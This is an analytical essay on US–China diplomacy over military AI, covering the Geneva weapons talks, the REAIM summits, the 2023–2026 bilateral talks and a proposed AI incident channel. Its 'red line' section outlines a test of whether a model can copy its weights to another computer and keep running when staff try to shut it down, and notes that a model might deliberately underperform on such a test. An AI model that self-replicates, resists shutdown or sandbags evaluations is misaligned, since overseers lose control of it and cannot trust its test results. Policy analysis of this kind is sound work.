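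Biological weapons are the closest match to military AI among the examples Araya and He give, because the same laboratory can make vaccines and weapons. They are not an encouraging precedent, because the 1972 convention that banned them had no inspection system and the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme for years after joining.

The first step of the argument is also in tension with the last. Nuclear arms control largely involved two governments, while Araya and He describe a world in which many states will have AI weapons. A bargain between Washington and Beijing would not bind Russia, Israel or Türkiye, so both governments would have to worry about those states as well as each other.

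The comparison does hold for narrower agreements. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 even though they didn't trust each other, and the agreement limited no weapons. The 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons is similar, since it concerns what commanders do and places no requirements on the companies that write the software. Araya and He report that American and Chinese scholars in unofficial talks compiled a common glossary of 25 AI terms, which is a small but useful step because China's support for a ban depends on agreed definitions.

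### From The Hague to A Coruña

The summits on responsible military AI were meant to produce less demanding commitments. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, China and the United States were among about sixty countries that endorsed a non-binding "Call to Action". The United States also announced its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the meeting. Araya and He describe the declaration as a framework for using AI in line with international law and under human control, and call it "an important first step".

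Araya and He acknowledge that China did not sign the American declaration but still hope the declaration could help rebuild global cooperation. That seems unlikely between these two countries while China stays out. China endorsed the text in The Hague, which suggests that it objected less to such principles than to joining commitments drawn up in Washington.

At the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in early 2026, only 35 countries backed the final document, and neither the United States nor China did. Horowitz and Kahn write in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that both also sent much smaller delegations than they had to the 2024 summit in South Korea. They blame much of the decline in support on the Trump administration's treatment of its allies, which they say left other countries wary of signing principles that the great powers might oppose.

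Horowitz and Kahn want middle powers to press on regardless of how far Washington and Beijing take part, which is nearly the opposite of what Araya and He propose. Horowitz and Kahn's approach may well help smaller armed forces use AI more safely, but it can't reduce the risk of an accident between American and Chinese forces near Taiwan. Xiao (2025) writes in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that the two countries have a special responsibility to govern military AI, but admits that their rivalry obstructs genuine dialogue.

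### Geneva, November 2026

The Geneva talks had more momentum. By September 2026, 76 states, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties, supported starting negotiations based on a text drafted by a group of government experts, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In October, 163 countries voted in a UN committee to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

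China abstained on a similar resolution in November 2025, when Washington and Moscow voted no. A few days earlier, in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025), it had supported negotiating a binding agreement "when the conditions are mature", once states agreed on what the weapons are and what the rules should cover. This condition lets China favour a treaty in principle without having to negotiate one while the definition remains in dispute, and China's own narrow definition helps prolong that dispute.

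The convention's review conference, which decides by consensus, ended before dawn on 21 November 2026. Løvold (2026) describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the wording weakened overnight. At about two in the morning, the draft still contained a call for states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions was gone. States now have until 2028 to draw up rules, but they have not decided whether these will be binding.

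China was not the main obstacle to a new protocol. *Bot Mutiny* lists it among the states that said they supported or were open to one, while Russia led the objections and the United States was reluctant to accept binding rules. In *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, a 2026 CIGI essay, Hiebert claims that both great powers are abandoning preventive initiatives, which fits A Coruña better than it fits China's conduct in Geneva. Still, China risked little by expressing willingness when Russia was likely to block the text anyway, and the outcome suits Beijing, which keeps its veto and has not had to accept anyone else's definition.

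The drafting will be a more serious test of China's position. Mako reports that 39 states have called for a ban on weapons that lack human control appropriate to the context, a far wider category than the one China supports banning. If Beijing accepts a ban close to that one by 2028, its support for a ban will mean much more than it does now.

The Geneva meeting also showed a limit to the case for rules agreed by Washington and Beijing, because Russia could have blocked even a joint text from the two. Some observers now want to negotiate outside the convention, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). That would remove Russia's veto, but China insists the convention is the most appropriate forum, and a treaty written elsewhere would bind China and the United States only if they joined.

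## US–China government talks on AI risk, 2023 to 2026

Russia can block rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva, but it cannot veto a bilateral agreement between the US and China. Araya and Alex He were hopeful about talks between the two countries, and took a November 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping as a sign that both governments understood the need to engage on military AI. Alex He and colleagues were more guarded, writing that tension between major powers can "easily derail international AI dialogues".

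### San Francisco and Geneva

Biden and Xi met south of San Francisco on 15 November 2023, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, and agreed that their governments would hold talks on the risks of advanced AI. According to Araya and He, the two sides also pledged to support defence policy talks, military meetings on maritime safety, and telephone links between operational commanders. Much of this restored military contacts that Beijing had cut off in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

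The two governments held the one-day AI talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after six months of arrangements. Tarun Chhabra of the White House's National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from the agencies for science, industry and the internet.

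Both sides explained how they approach AI safety. The Americans also raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry and argued that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. The meeting ended without a joint statement or a date for a second round.

The Geneva talks achieved little, partly because the two governments wanted to discuss different things. American officials had said beforehand that they would not negotiate over export controls, which Beijing considered the most pressing AI issue. Washington also wanted only to compare views on risk, not to reach an agreement. Two months later, Beijing suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. That is the kind of derailment He and colleagues had in mind, in which an unrelated dispute halts talks.

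### Human control of nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi reached one understanding on AI before Biden left office. On 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Alex He and colleagues place this agreement at "the APEC 2024 San Francisco meeting", but the 2024 summit was in Lima, Peru, and San Francisco hosted the 2023 summit. The Lima meeting took place three days before the CIGI workshop, which may be why the speakers had it in mind.

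The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, so the new development in Lima was China's agreement. Araya and He report that American and Chinese scholars in the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua had already reached consensus on human control of nuclear decisions. Officials on both sides could therefore see in advance that the wording was acceptable, though this doesn't prove that the scholars persuaded anyone.

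The statement covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI system that analyses satellite data could still mistake a rocket launch for a missile attack, and a president with full control over the decision could order a nuclear strike because of the false alarm. Neither government offered the other a way to check compliance, but this matters less than it would for most arms control because no leader has much reason to let a machine decide on a nuclear strike.

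### What the workshop report proposes

Alex He and colleagues want the two countries to go much further. They propose confidence-building measures, such as better communication channels, transparency agreements and ways to manage AI-related crises. They also call for international safety standards to prevent incompatible national rules, and for treaties that would ban or limit AI weapons and regulate AI in command systems, especially nuclear ones. These proposals follow a passage on the arms race and fit the topic Jinghan Zeng spoke on at the workshop.

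A proposed no-first-use policy for AI weapons would be hard to apply. Everyone would know who had broken a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, because a nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but observers of a missile strike can't tell whether software chose the target. The United States has also already used AI-enabled targeting in Iran, so a no-first-use promise would come late.

He and colleagues suggest building trust on concerns everyone shares, and name biased data, the truthfulness of AI systems, fraud prevention and human safety. Fraud is a sensible place to start because the two governments already work together on it. Xiong (2026), in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, reports that Xi told Donald Trump in November 2026 that cooperation against telephone and online fraud had yielded positive results. AI makes such fraud easier by imitating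 voices and writing convincing messages, so police forces could add AI-enabled fraud to their existing work.

Truthfulness is a much worse starting point for talks. American and Chinese officials could agree that a model should not invent medical advice, but not on which answers about history or politics are correct. For example, a chatbot that accurately described the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989 would break China's content rules.

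### What a red line would require

The most ambitious proposal in He and colleagues' workshop report is for international "red lines". Governments would define worst-case scenarios and set up early warning systems that show when AI development is approaching one. The report includes no worked example.

The two governments could agree that no AI system may copy itself to other computers without human approval. Chinese and Western scientists endorsed a similar rule at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, so the idea has support in both countries.

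The governments would first have to define copying and approval. Companies routinely run thousands of copies of a model, and an AI agent may start some of them as part of its job, so the rule would have to distinguish copies on computers that the operator controls from copies elsewhere. The governments would also have to decide who can approve copying. If any user can, a criminal could tell a model to spread without breaking the rule, but if only the developer can, the rule would be almost impossible to apply to open-weight models.

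They would then need a test. A laboratory could put a model in a sealed network and see whether it can get into another computer, move its own weights there, start a working copy and keep that copy running when staff try to shut it down. The ability to do each step separately might be an early warning, even if the model has never done them all in a row.

If a model succeeds in 1 percent of attempts, a laboratory that runs the test 100 times has about a 37 percent chance of never seeing it succeed, and one that runs it 300 times has about a 5 percent chance. The governments would have to agree on the number of runs, which tools the model gets and how hard the testers try to bring out its abilities, since a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. A model that detects the test might also deliberately underperform.

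Disclosure is the most sensitive part. Each government could tell the other that a model had reached the warning level, when this happened and what the developer was doing about it, without sharing the model's weights or explaining how the developer trained it. But a rival would still learn how capable an unreleased model was, and a government that feared losing its lead would be tempted to delay the message.

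Checking would also be lopsided, because American testers can download China's open-weight models and run the test themselves, while Chinese testers cannot do this with closed American models. Beijing would probably ask for something in return, such as tests by a body that both sides trust. If Chinese companies close their best models once they catch up, as Alex He expects, Washington would lose its independent check as well.

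### Two years without official talks

The Geneva meeting had no follow-up for more than two years. Alex He and colleagues see Track 1.5 and Track 2 dialogues between China and the West as a substitute when diplomacy is strained. They write that these dialogues have expanded since 2022 and keep technical and policy exchanges going.

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue supports the case for unofficial talks, since it kept meeting while the official channel was inactive. Unofficial participants can also try out ideas without committing their governments, so mistakes have smaller consequences. But scholars cannot answer a hotline or order a company to test a model, so their work has an effect only if officials eventually take it up.

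Unofficial talks remained useful after the official ones resumed. In October 2026, experts at a Brookings event discussed how to run the new government dialogue, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

### The 2026 dialogue and the incident channel

Trump and Xi agreed to open that dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that in September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York and kept export controls on chips out of the discussion. China's commerce ministry said that month that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue within their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had already held their first AI dialogue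 in Geneva, so the ministry's "first" applies only to the trade channel.

Trump and Xi's public positions on AI were far apart when they met in Washington on 24 September. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes Trump as wanting to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and saying that this was China's position too. But Xi urged safeguards at the meeting, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) shows.

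Even so, the two governments announced a standing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical, though Washington promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and Beijing "in November 2026". The American text also uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said that both leaders had agreed on this term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but the Chinese text uses "AI".

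On 10 November, Bessent said that the United States and China would share testing methods and alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The meaning of "incident" matters because it could cover a stolen model, an AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computers, or a laboratory test that goes wrong without harming anyone. A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

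Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

Bessent described a more specific agreement the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes. In the same interview, he said that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first promise would require a person to take part in every decision to strike, while under the second a general could approve a campaign and leave the individual strikes to machines.

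It is also unclear how far Beijing agrees with either version. In Xiong's account, from the state news agency Xinhua, Xi calls for AI to remain under human control, but there is no mention of an agreement on military decisions. Both governments published the commitment on nuclear weapons after the Lima meeting, so it remains firmer than what Bessent described until Beijing confirms his account.

Xinhua's account does not mention a session of the new dialogue either, and in early December it was unclear whether the session promised for November had taken place. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

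### Whether the talks are worth having

Beijing used the Geneva meeting on AI risk to complain about export controls, which gives sceptics of the talks some support. The 2026 talks handled this better because Bessent kept chips off the agenda. But the dispute worsened three days before the Shenzhen meeting, when the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. The leaders still met and discussed AI. This suggests that the talks can survive a dispute, though both governments also wanted to protect a trade truce at the time.

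That truce is also a weakness, because the dialogue is tied to trade consultations and a collapse over tariffs could end the AI talks too. Analysts already saw the new chip curbs and an unfinished tariff deal as tests of a fragile détente, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

A second complaint is that the wrong people attend. An expert on relations with the United States led China's delegation in Geneva, and the 2026 dialogue began among trade negotiators. Leaders listen to such officials, which helps when a decision is needed, but the officials cannot judge whether a test of whether an AI model can copy itself is reliable. The incident channel would need engineers for the same reason. If an AI agent running on Chinese servers attacked American power companies and Beijing said that nobody had ordered it, Washington would have to decide quickly whether that was true or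 cover for a deliberate attack. Server logs and the name of the model would help if someone on the American side could interpret them.

The most serious objection is the lack of verification, which weakens promises about human control of weapons just as it would weaken a treaty on those weapons. This objection applies much less to an exchange of testing methods, because each side can try the other's methods on its own models and see whether they work.

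In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis. Past crises support their argument. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though a line between them existed. Regular, low-stakes exchanges about testing or fraud would give officials on both sides a reason to know each other and practice in responding to each other.
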